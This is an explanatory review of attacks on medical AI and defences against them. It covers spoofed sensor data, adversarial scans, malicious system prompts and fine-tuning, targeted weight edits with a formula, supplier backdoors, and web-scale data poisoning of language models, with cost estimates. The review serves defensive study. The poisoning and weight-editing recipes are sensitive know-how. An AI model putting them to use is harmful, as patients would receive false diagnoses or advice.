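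*ROAST* describes a way to train detectors of altered glucose readings and intensive-care data. Some patients' glucose is often high, so a detector trained on everyone may learn to treat false high values as normal. The method simulates an attack on each patient and scores its impact at each moment as S · (x′ − x)², where S is the strength of the link between that reading and the outcome the model predicts. It then trains the detector on data from the patients with the lower scores, along with altered readings from the same patients.

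This raised recall, the share of attacks caught, by an average of 16.2% against a black-box attack and 3.93% against a one-step white-box attack, compared with training on normal data from everyone. About 10 of the 16.2 points come from just one of the nine combinations of detector and dataset, which had a gain of 89.8%. For one widely used type of detector, which compares each reading with its nearest neighbours, the share of warnings that were correct fell from 60% to 39% under the white-box attack.

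In a wider comparison of five detectors and four attacks, the method still missed more than a quarter of the altered readings on average. Against projected gradient descent, its recall was 0.62, slightly lower than the 0.65 from training on all patients with altered readings included.

Even the "white-box" attackers in these tests knew only the prediction model and ignored the detector, which is equivalent to setting λ to zero. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who used both terms could lower recall, but they leave that test to future work.

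*DSTAN-Med* uses a neural network that compares readings across six sensors and, separately, across time. When the alterations were smallest, the network caught 68–73% of attacks in three datasets, 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points more than the best competing method. A plausibility filter then cancels an alert if every reading lies within set limits and none has changed too fast. The filter raised the share of alerts that were correct by 3.1 to 4.2 percentage points and caused almost no additional missed attacks.

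That filter could help an attacker who knows its limits. For heart rate, the limits are 20 to 300 beats a minute and a change of no more than five beats a minute between consecutive readings. At 25 readings a second, an attacker could raise the apparent rate from 80 to 130 in about half a second without breaking either limit. If the other channels looked ordinary, the filter would cancel any alert the network had raised.

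The designers argue that an attacker on the network wouldn't know enough about the patient's current state to stay within the limits and still deceive anyone. But they assume the attacker can intercept the patient's readings, which would supply much of that knowledge. Their test attacks weren't generated to stay within the filter's limits, so the small effect they measured doesn't show whether attacks designed to do so would succeed. They also altered only one channel at a time, and left coordinated attacks and attackers with full knowledge of the detector for later work.

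### Noise as a test for altered scans

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposes a detector for scans that needs no training. It adds a little random noise to an image and measures how much the model's prediction changes. On a clean image, the prediction should barely change. The tiny pattern in an adversarial example is more fragile, so noise tends to disrupt it and move the prediction back towards the right answer. The detector flags an image if the change exceeds two standard deviations of the changes seen on clean images.

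The detector was tested with four attacks and three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. With the noise set at 3%, it caught an average of 94.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images. The detection rate excludes attacks that failed to change the diagnosis, which is reasonable because a failed attack does little harm.

It matters more that each repeated-step attack stopped as soon as the model's answer changed. This leaves the image just past the boundary between two diagnoses, where a small disturbance can easily change the diagnosis back. An attacker who took a few more steps could move the image further into the wrong class.

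Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that nobody can craft an attack adapted to their method, because noise destroys information. They didn't test one, and there is reason to doubt the claim. Ono and colleagues calculated their false heartbeat to work on average over many random positions. An attacker could calculate a change to a scan that likewise works on average over many samples of random noise. The change might have to be larger, and only a test would show whether it would become visible. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska concede that their method would be weaker against visible patches. It would probably also miss a convincing forged tumour, since a little noise wouldn't make the tumour disappear.

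Some attacks on models don't rely on fine noise that blurring or compression can remove. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used an image generator to redraw X-rays so that a classifier would misread them. The AUC of one multi-disease classifier fell from 0.80 to 0.44. Blurring or compressing the images raised it to only 0.46, and training the classifier with a large share of such images raised it to only 0.54.

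### When high detection rates mislead

A detector's accuracy on spliced heart recordings depends heavily on the attacks it has already seen. Deshpande, Getnet and Dargie (2025), in *Detection of Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Using Hybrid Machine Learning*, recorded 54 people during everyday activities and replaced parts of one person's ECG with another's. Their best networks distinguished spliced four-second pieces from untouched ones with more than 99% accuracy on average. The task was easier than detecting replay in IoMT-SecAlarmBench, where results were at chance level, because the networks learned from the same six splicing patterns that appeared in the test and half of all the pieces contained a splice. An attacker who replayed the patient's own earlier heartbeats would leave no trace of a second person.

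A detector can also score well by relying on something unrelated to the attack. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tested this on a separate public dataset that combines network traffic with vital signs. A classifier caught every attack when its inputs included details such as the sending machine's address. Without those details and some related network markers, it caught 49% of attacks. It had largely learned which machine the attacks came from, and a real attacker could use a different one.

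Ugwuabonyi and Perkins conclude that catching consistent attacks probably requires information from outside the waveform, such as a longer stretch of the patient's history, records of which device sent the data, or cryptographic authentication. Authentication lets the receiver check that data hasn't changed since the device signed it, so it could expose tampering on the wireless link. It wouldn't detect a patient moving an electrode, because the device would sign the false reading.

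### Do clinicians notice?

Clinicians often miss fake images, even when they know to look for them. AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?* describes a study, published in March 2026, of 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries. According to Healthcare in Europe, the researchers first asked the radiologists to rate the technical quality of a set of images, without telling them that ChatGPT had generated some of them. Only 41% noticed the generated images. Once they were told, they distinguished real images from fake ones with an average accuracy of 75%. The 41% figure is closer to ordinary practice, where radiologists aren't warned that images may be fake.

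Fakes built from a real image are harder to spot. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two commercial image generators to produce X-rays showing four conditions, such as pneumonia and a collapsed lung. Some came from a written description alone. For others, the generator also received a healthy person's X-ray and added the disease to it. Four radiologists then judged these images one at a time, mixed with 320 real ones.

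| Images | Share the radiologists called fake |
|---|---|
| Generated from text alone | 56.1% |
| Generated from a healthy person's X-ray | 34.0% |
| Real | 7.6% |

The radiologists missed about two-thirds of the fakes built from a healthy X-ray, although their only task was to look for fakes. The lowest detection rate for either generator was 30.2%. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues had to train their own program to forge lung cancers, whereas the generators in this study are general-purpose products that follow written instructions. The study covered still X-rays from one hospital and didn't test whether the fakes would fool a diagnostic model or pass through a hospital's image system.

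Evidence on heart traces (ECGs) is thinner and less consistent. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three cardiologists sorted 50 real and generated ECGs with accuracies of 52%, 44% and 44%, close to chance. In *MedalCare-XL*, two clinicians correctly sorted 83% of 200 ECGs, but the fakes came from a simulation of the heart's electrical activity. In *GenECG*, accuracy fell from 63.9% to 53.3% as the researchers used the clinicians' comments to improve the images. Those images were redrawn from real recordings, so the study tested the realism of the printout rather than of the heartbeat.

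None of these ECG studies altered a trace to mislead a diagnostic model. In attacks that did, the alterations ranged from Ono and colleagues' conspicuous waveforms to the invisible changes to stored ECGs that Wu and colleagues describe.

A clinician who doesn't notice an alteration may still reach the right diagnosis. Pal and colleagues asked a clinician to interpret the X-rays they had redrawn to fool classifiers. The interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of images in a test with one disease and 73.8% in a test with many. For most of these images, a doctor reading independently would therefore disagree with the model and might catch its error. Where the interpretation changed, the attack may have altered the apparent disease, although one person's readings can also vary from day to day. Independent reading is a safeguard only if someone reads the image before seeing or acting on the model's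 answer. It fails when the false measurement is convincing, as with the forged CT scans.

Radiologists became better at picking out a fake X-ray they had missed when Wang and colleagues showed it beside the real X-ray of the patient whose report it was based on. But an attacker who replaces a scan in a hospital's store removes the real image, so the radiologist would have at best an older scan of the same patient to compare with the fake.

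## What does tampering with the classifier involve?

An attacker who can change the classifier can change diagnoses without altering any patient's data. In the earlier three-input example, the model adds b = −0.4 to a weighted sum of the inputs and diagnoses disease when the score is above zero. If an intruder changes b to −0.2, every patient's score rises by 0.2. The patient who scored −0.1 now scores +0.1, and the model diagnoses disease in everyone who used to score between −0.2 and 0. The intruder has not seen any of these patients' readings, and the change also applies to future patients.

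Whether an accuracy test would show the change depends on which patients score in that band. If 3% of the test patients are healthy people who score between −0.2 and 0, and no diseased patients do, accuracy drops by three percentage points. If the band contains mostly diseased patients whom the model used to miss, accuracy rises. The AUC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to every score preserves that order.

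Changing a weight is more selective. If the intruder raises the first weight from 2 to 2.5 instead, each score rises by half the first input, which is 0.15 for a patient whose first input is 0.3 and 0.4 for one whose first input is 0.8. A large model has billions of weights, which gives an intruder many more ways to limit the damage to particular patients or topics.

### Routes to a changed classifier

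The table compares the ways an attacker can change a classifier. An accuracy test here checks the model's answers on a set of labelled cases. It cannot reveal tampering that happened after the developer ran the test.

| Route | What the attacker must be able to change | Patients affected | How long it lasts | Would an accuracy test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing stored weights | The parameter file | Everyone whose data goes to that copy | Until someone restores the file | Only if the test covers the edited behaviour |
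| Malicious fine-tuning | A copy of the model, which a clinic then installs | Everyone who gets the targeted kind of advice | Until the clinic replaces the model | Not if it covers only other topics |
| Supplier's backdoor | The supplier's training or files, and later the patient's input | Patients of any customer, if their input contains the trigger | Until the customer replaces the model | No, unless a test case contains the trigger |
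| Federated learning | One member's updates | Patients at every member hospital | Until honest updates or a reset undo it | Only if the errors are common or the test targets them |
| Altered code | The software that runs the model | Everyone served by that installation | Until someone reinstalls clean software | Only on the installed system, after the change |
| Memory fault | The memory of the running computer | Everyone served by that computer | Usually until the program reloads its parameters | Only while the fault is present |
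| Data poisoning | Some of the training examples | Everyone, or one group of patients | Until the developer retrains on clean data | Often if errors are widespread, rarely if they are narrow |

### Editing stored weights

Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, describe attacks that tamper with a model's storage. This requires ordinary computer access, such as an administrator's login. Choosing a useful edit is harder than opening the file, because the weights aren't labelled to show which ones affect a given answer.

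One way to find them is to treat part of a language model as a lookup table. In Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, a layer with weights W turns a key k, which represents a subject such as insulin, into a value v = Wk, which represents something associated with it. To replace v with a false value v′, the attacker changes the weights to

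W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v′, so the layer now produces the false association. For any other key q, the output changes in proportion to uᵀq. If the attacker chooses u so that uᵀq is close to zero for most other subjects, the edit barely changes the model's other answers. The calculation uses the model's gradients, so this attacker needs to read the parameters as well as write to them.

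Han and colleagues tested the method on four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,025 false medical statements, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar (it treats high blood sugar). Each attack altered about 1.1% of the weights and made the false answer much more likely and the true one less likely, even when the researchers reworded the question. The edits also succeeded more often than ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements, and affected unrelated answers less.

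The researchers also wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam. The edited version of Llama-3 gave a different answer from the original 36.0% of the time. A different answer isn't necessarily wrong, since the original model made mistakes too. The other 64% of answers stayed the same, so a planted falsehood often didn't change the answer to the question it targeted.

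Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, did not change after the attacks. This suggests that the edits did no general damage, but perplexity is a coarse test that one wrong drug dose would barely affect. Han and colleagues also found that the false facts were still there at the end of a conversation that had moved on to other subjects, which is unsurprising because a conversation doesn't change the weights.

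To detect such edits, Han and colleagues suggest comparing the model file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with that of the official version. The two won't match if the hospital has legitimately fine-tuned the model, so it would need a trusted hash for each approved version. They also propose keeping a permanent record of every update, and requiring automated medical tests and clinician review before an update is installed. Nobody has tested these measures widely in practice. The models studied are old and small by current standards, so the success rates of the edits may not apply to newer ones.

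### Malicious fine-tuning compared with altered prompts

An attacker can also change a model by training it further on harmful answers. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared this with an attack that leaves the parameters unchanged. They used summaries of 1,200 hospital discharge notes, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The models had to decide whether to recommend a Covid-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which diagnostic tests to order.

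For the prompt attack, the researchers added a malicious instruction to the system prompt, the hidden text that an app's operator places before each user's question. This attack requires write access to the app's instructions but not to the patient's notes or the model's weights. For the fine-tuning attack, the researchers trained the models on the harmful answers the prompt attack had produced, then asked them ordinary questions. They also fine-tuned each model on normal answers for comparison.

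| Model and recommendation | No attack | Altered prompt | Fine-tuned on normal answers | Fine-tuned on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o: dangerous drug pair | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o: ultrasound | 43.3% | 93.5% | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B: vaccine | 99.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3 70B: dangerous drug pair | 3.0% | 86.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
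| Llama-3.3 70B: ultrasound | 40.0% | 98.0% | 36.3% | 100% |
| PMC-Llama 13B: vaccine | 36.0% | 11.9% | 88.6% | 2.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B: dangerous drug pair | 2.5% | 11.4% | 1.5% | 74.1% |
| PMC-Llama 13B: ultrasound | 7.5% | 12.9% | 23.9% | 84.6% |

Altering the prompt and fine-tuning the weights did similar damage to the two general models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3, so an attacker who could rewrite the prompt would have gained little by changing the weights. PMC-Llama, a specialised medical model, followed instructions poorly. The altered prompt affected it much less, but fine-tuning changed most of its answers. None of the tasks was to name a disease. The task closest to diagnosis was ordering tests, where the harm is unnecessary procedures.

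An altered prompt affects the users of one app, and the operator can end the attack by restoring the original text, while altered weights can affect every hospital that installs them. Yang and colleagues recommend letting users see all the prompts an app uses, which would expose an altered prompt but not altered weights.

The harm grew as the researchers increased the share of harmful answers in the training set. For CT scans and X-rays, it levelled off once that share reached about 75%. An attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process can easily reach that share, but someone who can only slip a few examples into a hospital's own training set probably can't.

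General medical exams were a poor check for tampering. Yang and colleagues gave three sets of exam-style questions to versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on either normal or harmful answers. The harmful versions scored between 6.5 percentage points lower and 2.7 points higher than their normal counterparts. A buyer with only the harmful version would have had no reason to think its score was low, but a short test on vaccine advice would have exposed the change immediately.

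Fine-tuning on harmful answers also left larger values in the matrices that stored the changes to Llama-3.3. When Yang and colleagues shrank the largest values, the success rate of the X-ray attack fell from 100% to 72%, but other attacks were harder to weaken. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a model's weights are unusually large without a clean version to compare. Rewording the questions helped more with GPT-4o, where it cut the success rate of the fine-tuning attack by an average of 43 percentage points. The reduction was about 10 points when the attacker had also trained the model on reworded questions.

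### Backdoors from a supplier

A backdoor can leave every ordinary test result unchanged. Suppose a supplier alters the three-input model so that it adds 1 to the score whenever the third input is exactly 0.777. If no test patient has that value, the model's accuracy and AUC stay the same. The supplier or an accomplice can later cause a false diagnosis by entering 0.777 as the third input in a patient's record.

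Researchers usually plant backdoors through training instead of writing a rule that responds to the trigger by hand. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) tested triggers that caused false alarms and others that caused missed detections. Poisoning more of the training data or strengthening the trigger made both kinds work more often, and the altered records still looked normal.

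A trigger can be missing data instead of a false reading. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* used gaps in patients' records, which are common because staff don't take every measurement every time. The researchers replaced up to 5% of the training data with records that contained the trigger and had the opposite outcome, then trained four models to predict deaths. An attacker might be able to activate such a backdoor just by leaving out certain measurements.

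One backdoored model could reach many hospitals, because clinical researchers often build on shared language models, as *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes.

Planting a backdoor can take very few examples. No genuine example contains the trigger, so adding more clean data does little to weaken the false pattern. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* cites experiments in which 100 to 500 poisoned samples were enough, regardless of dataset size. The AI company Anthropic used a small number of documents to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text. That trigger made the models produce gibberish, which is probably easier to achieve than a plausible false diagnosis.

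*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities* also describes a hypothetical insider who adds 250 poisoned images to a collection of a million, causing a model to miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups for years. The backdoor experiments are weak support for this scenario because a collection that size would probably contain many genuine images from the same groups, which would counteract the poisoned ones.

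### Federated updates, altered code and memory faults

In federated learning, the central server usually averages the updates member hospitals send. Suppose ten hospitals share the three-input model, and nine propose no change to b. If the tenth proposes adding 2, the average change is +0.2, and b moves from −0.4 to −0.2 for all ten. The server can't check the proposal against the tenth hospital's records because federated learning keeps those records private.

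A limit on the size of each update would slow this attacker. If the server caps every proposal at 0.1, the attacker can move b by only 0.01 per round and needs 20 rounds. During that time, the honest hospitals may start proposing corrections, because the model would be making more mistakes on their patients. They might also gradually undo the damage after the attacker leaves.

Changing the code can have the same effect as changing a parameter. If an intruder changes the rule "diagnose disease when the score is above 0" to "above −0.2", the same patients get false diagnoses as when b rises by 0.2. The parameter file is unchanged and its hash still matches, so a clinic would also have to check the software to detect the change. Breier and colleagues cite research that found security flaws in TensorFlow, Torch and Caffe, popular software packages for building and running neural networks. A flaw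 in a shared package could expose many models, but an attacker would still have to exploit it on each system.

A memory fault changes the parameters only in the running computer. Computers store numbers as strings of bits, each 0 or 1. In the common 32-bit format, −0.4 and −0.2 differ by a single bit, so flipping that bit would produce the whole shift in the example. Flipping the sign bit would turn −0.4 into +0.4 and raise every score by 0.8, while flipping the last bit would make almost no difference.

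Breier and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers caused misclassifications by inducing hardware faults. They consider such attacks more demanding because the attacker needs physical access to the device. The saved file remains correct, so checking it won't detect the attack. Restarting the program normally removes the fault, so the evidence might disappear before anyone investigates a false diagnosis.

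### How poisoned data reaches the parameters

A data poisoner changes the parameters without opening the file that holds them. In the three-input model, let z be the weighted sum of the inputs before the model adds b. With b = −0.4, the model diagnoses disease when z is above 0.4. Suppose training sets this cutoff halfway between the average z of the healthy examples (0.1) and the average z of 100 diseased examples (0.7).

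An attacker now adds 50 records labelled "diseased", with an average z of −0.5. The average for the diseased group falls to (100 × 0.7 − 50 × 0.5) / 150 = 0.3. The cutoff therefore falls to 0.2, which is the same as changing b to −0.2. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but each example still influences the result. This attacker needed many false records to outweigh the 100 genuine ones, and had to know the averages to aim for a particular cutoff.

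In an early medical study, *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015) tested poisoning on models for several conditions, including hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid gland). They generated false training records for six learning algorithms and five health-care datasets. The records could either push the model towards a chosen class or cause errors in general. Qayyum and colleagues describe the attacker in the hypothyroid experiments as wanting to prevent a diagnosis.

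Some of the attacks worked when the attacker had only summary statistics about the training data. Others worked with no access to the existing data, though less well.

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, studied models that predict a number, such as a drug dose, instead of a class. When 2% of the training samples were false, a model's mean squared error rose to 150% of its previous level. Newaz and colleagues tested their models of wearable and bedside data with 10%, 20% and 30% false samples. Few outsiders could supply that much of a hospital's training data, although a database administrator might.

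Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues proposed detecting poisoning by watching several measures of accuracy for unexpected changes. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* points out that an attack on a small subset of cases is harder to find because it affects only a few test results. For example, if 2% of test patients have hypothyroidism and a poisoned model misses half of them, overall accuracy falls by just one percentage point. Measuring accuracy separately for each disease would make the problem obvious, provided the test labels were correct.

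A change in how strongly an input affects a model's diagnoses may be another sign of tampering. Megdadi and Butt (2025), in *Using XAI Techniques to Detect Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks on Healthcare Applications*, monitored the influence of each type of patient data on a model's hypothyroid diagnoses. A sudden drop in the influence of a thyroid hormone test, for instance, would be suspicious. Megdadi and Butt acknowledge that the method requires some idea of what the attacker wants, and that it can raise false alarms and miss attacks.

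### Misinformation in web-scale training data

Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the web, so an attacker may be able to poison a model just by publishing a page. In 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated this attack by adding false medical information to the Pile, a popular collection of training text. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that even a small amount of false information could produce harmful models.

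In the vaccine misinformation experiment described in Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, more than 10% of the model's answers contained wrong information when 0.01% of its training data was false. Even with a tenth as much false data (0.001%), more than 7% of its answers were harmful. Unpoisoned models also give some harmful answers, so the attack didn't cause all of the 7%.

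Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters would take 40,000 false articles and cost less than $100. The articles would make up 0.001% of the model's training data, or 20 million of its 2 trillion tokens (pieces of words), which is about 500 tokens per article. The researchers did not carry out this attack, and their estimate covers only the cost of writing the articles. The attacker would also have to get them into the training data. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, describes how an attacker could hide false articles in a web page's invisible code and time them to appear when developers collect new text.

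This attacker never gains access to the hospital, the model or any patient's record. The false information could reach users of every product built on the poisoned model, although a patient would be affected only if the model gave false advice about their care. The poisoned models passed standard medical tests.

Developers usually train a language model again after this first stage, to make it more helpful and less harmful. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested whether the extra training removes the poison, using models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the original data poisoned, three of four types of attack still had a measurable effect afterwards. An attack that only stopped the model from giving useful answers persisted even with 0.001% of the data poisoned. None of the four was designed to cause a false diagnosis, but the results suggest that developers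 can't rely on later training to remove poison.

Alber and colleagues also built a program that checks a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Because the program checks answers instead of parameters, it might also catch false facts planted by editing weights or fine-tuning. It wouldn't help with a poisoned scan classifier that misses a tumour, because calling a particular patient healthy doesn't contradict any general medical fact.

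## Why are attacks that leave the model unchanged a distinct case?

A clinic can confirm that its model is unchanged and still get a wrong diagnosis from altered input data. A threat model that covers only the parameters would leave out this attack. The attack also differs from model tampering in who can fix the weakness, how many patients it affects and how much the attacker has to get right.

### How input manipulation differs from model tampering

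A digital signature can show whether anyone has changed a model's files. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes how this works. The developer computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The clinic recomputes the hashes from its own copy and compares them with the list, ideally just before loading the model into memory. A mismatch means the files have changed since signing, whether on the website that distributed the model or inside the clinic. Such changes range from slight edits of the weights to hidden behaviours built into the architecture, according to Google (2025).

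An altered ECG passes this check because it isn't one of the model's files. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can also sign a statement about the model, such as its score on a test dataset, but that statement stays true during an attack on the input because the model would still get the same score on that test. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks during use as fooling the model without corrupting it. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the attacker may never access the computers that host the model.

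The weak point may belong to a company that did not help build the model. In the glucose scenario, the attacker got in through a Bluetooth link, while the server and the pump worked as designed. The model's developer may be unable to repair the link, and the link's maker may not know which models depend on it. Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2018, five vendors supplied about half of the American market for record systems and hundreds supplied the rest, and the vendors had no shared way to verify that a message was intact.

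Input manipulation usually harms only the patients whose data the attacker alters. In the three-input model, raising one patient's first input changes only that patient's result, whereas raising b can change anyone's. An attacker who wants to harm a thousand people would normally have to alter a thousand recordings. But a few altered recordings are hard to notice in the model's overall results. Altering one recording in 10,000 lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

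Some points on the path are exceptions because they carry many patients' data, such as a hospital's image store. Finlayson and colleagues also describe a hypothetical ophthalmologist who fixes a patterned patch to a camera lens so that a model reads every retina as diseased. A threat model should therefore list the number of patients at risk separately. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers for "multi-patient harm views", according to 24x7.

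An attacker who alters a recording also needs the change to survive the processing between the recording and the model. Let r′ be the altered recording and F the filtering, cutting and rescaling that produce the model's input, x′ = F(r′). The attack works only if f_θ(F(r′)) is the diagnosis the attacker wants and r′ looks plausible for that patient. Adding a slow 0.1 Hz wave to the ECG in Ono and colleagues' system would achieve little, because their filter would remove it. An intruder who overwrites b doesn't have to meet either condition.

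These conditions are easier to meet for some kinds of data, such as medical images. Hospitals take these images from standard positions with standard exposure, so an attacker doesn't have to allow for the changing angles and light that complicate attacks on self-driving cars. For any kind of data, the simplest solution is often to use a genuine recording, which already has the right frequencies and looks plausible.

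### Adversarial examples and false measurements

An adversarial example makes the model misinterpret its input, while a false measurement misleads even a reader who interprets it correctly. A competent doctor who saw only the altered signal would still reach the right diagnosis in the first case, but would make the same mistake as the model in the second.

Standard definitions of adversarial examples include the condition that people still recognise the altered input as belonging to its original class. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, describe an altered image that a model puts in a new class but people do not. The attack on stored ECGs that Wu and colleagues reviewed fits that description. In the original study, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), clinicians compared 250 pairs of traces and judged that both traces belonged to the same class in an average of 246.5 pairs.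 The altered trace still contained the evidence for the right diagnosis, so the error was the model's.

A better model would not have helped against the forged lung scans or the false glucose readings, because the model correctly interpreted the data it received.

The two kinds of attack can also require different checks. Suppose a fraudulent clinic wants an insurer's model to find disease in a healthy patient. It could submit a real image of somebody else's diseased eye. Finlayson and colleagues note that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer could compare the new image with the patient's earlier ones and see that it shows a different person. An adversarial example would pass this check because it keeps the patient's features. An old image of the same patient would also pass, though it is a false measurement if the patient's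 condition has since changed.

### Real illness and falsified readings in causal notation

Researchers who study cause and effect write do(A = a) when something from outside sets A to the value a. This differs from merely observing that A equals a. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins use the notation to separate illness from tampering. In simplified form, with x = g(S, η) as before:

- Real illness is do(S = s). The patient's state changes, and the measured signal x changes as a result.
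- A falsified reading is do(x = x′). The signal changes, and the patient's state S stays as it was.

If the sensors work, do(S = s) should affect every sensor that responds to the illness, whereas do(x = x′) affects only the signals that the attacker can write to. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins call this an idealisation, because real sensors differ in their delay, sensitivity and noise. The notation also shows what changed but not why. A detached electrode changes x without changing S, just as an attacker does, so a mismatch between two sensors is evidence of a bad measurement but not necessarily of an attack.

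A replayed ECG shows why even a perfect classifier can fail. Suppose a patient has a normal heart rhythm on Monday, and the monitor records a trace x₁. The classifier correctly reports that the rhythm is normal. On Thursday the patient is in atrial fibrillation, but an attacker replaces the new trace with Monday's:

- Monday: S = normal, x = x₁, and f_θ(x₁) = normal, which is correct.
- Thursday: S = fibrillation, do(x = x₁), and f_θ(x₁) = normal, which is wrong.

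A classifier with fixed parameters has to give the same answer to the same input, so it could be right on Thursday only if it had been wrong on Monday. More training data, a larger model or a more careful doctor reading the same trace would not change this, because x₁ contains no information about Thursday.

Probabilities make the loss of information clearer. Suppose 10% of the patients on a ward have fibrillation. Their traces look healthy 5% of the time, and other patients' traces look healthy 95% of the time. Seeing a healthy trace should lower the estimated probability of fibrillation from 10% to about 0.6%. But if somebody inserts a healthy trace whatever the patient's state, the probability remains 10%:

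P(S | do(x = x′)) = P(S)

A doctor who doesn't know about the replacement would still estimate the risk at 0.6%. The true risk may be well above 10%, since an attacker who wants to hide an illness will choose patients who have it.

If the attacker has changed only x, a second measurement, y, can restore the missing information because y still depends on the patient's actual state. The second measurement does not help if the attacker can also write to y.

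### Which defences address which kind of access?

The table sets five defences against adversarial examples, false measurements and changes to the model.

| Defence | What it limits | Adversarial example | False measurement | Changed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights secret | Reading the parameters | Harder to design, though a surrogate may be enough | Little effect | A precise edit is harder to choose |
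| Signing the model | Writing to the model's files unnoticed | No effect | No effect | Reveals changes since signing |
| Robust training | The damage that small input changes can do | Fewer succeed, up to the size used in training | No effect | No effect |
| Authenticating the sensor | Writing to the signal unnoticed after it leaves the sensor | Reveals changes beyond the sensor | Reveals changes beyond the sensor | No effect |
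| Repeating the measurement independently | Reliance on a signal the attacker can write to | Usually gives the right answer | Reveals the error if the condition is still present | Helps only if a person or another model reads the repeat |

Robust training has no effect on false measurements because of the way it works. In its usual form, adversarial training, the developer looks for the parameters that minimise the average of the worst error an attacker could cause:

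min over θ of E[ max over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

The inner search finds the most damaging small change to each training example, and the outer one trains the model to give the changed example its original label y. This makes sense for an adversarial example, because y is still the correct label for x′. Doing the same with the replayed ECG would mean labelling a healthy trace "fibrillation". A model trained on many such examples would start to misdiagnose healthy people.

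Even against adversarial examples, the protection is limited. Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. For some inputs, this makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size would alter the result, but it also tends to reduce accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues see an ethical problem in giving up accuracy for protection. If a hospital tests 100,000 patients, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more wrong results, which is worth accepting only if attacks would otherwise do more harm.

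Authenticating a sensor protects the signal itself. According to the FDA, authentication should prove that the data came from a known, trusted source and that nobody altered it on the way. In one method described by Bagley and colleagues, each device receives a secret key during manufacture and uses it to answer a challenge from the receiver. To prevent replay, the receiver can include a nonce, a number that it uses only once, and the sensor can sign the nonce together with the new reading. A trace recorded on Monday and replayed on Thursday would carry Monday's nonce, so the receiver would reject it. An ordinary error-detecting code catches accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because an attacker who alters the data can compute a new code.

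If a phone checks the sensor's signature and then passes on unsigned readings, malware on the phone can change them afterwards. To detect such changes, the computer that runs the model would have to check the sensor's original signature itself.

A signature does not help if the signal is already false when the sensor records it, as with a moved electrode or the patch on the camera lens. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices store a hash of every picture as they take it, which would expose later editing. They acknowledge that a patch in front of the lens would defeat this, because the device would hash the altered picture.

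Repeating the measurement can catch these cases if the repeat uses a different device, its data reaches the clinic by a different route, and staff watch the patient during the test. For example, a finger-prick test can check a suspicious reading from a glucose monitor. Repeats work less well for conditions that come and go, because a normal ECG on Friday doesn't prove that Thursday's was false. If two measurements disagree, staff also have to decide which one to believe. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tested a program meant to identify which signal an attacker had altered, the ECG or the pulse. It was right for 86% of attacks overall but only 54% of replays, where chance would give 50%. Staff may therefore need a third measurement.

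### Where the distinction becomes a matter of degree

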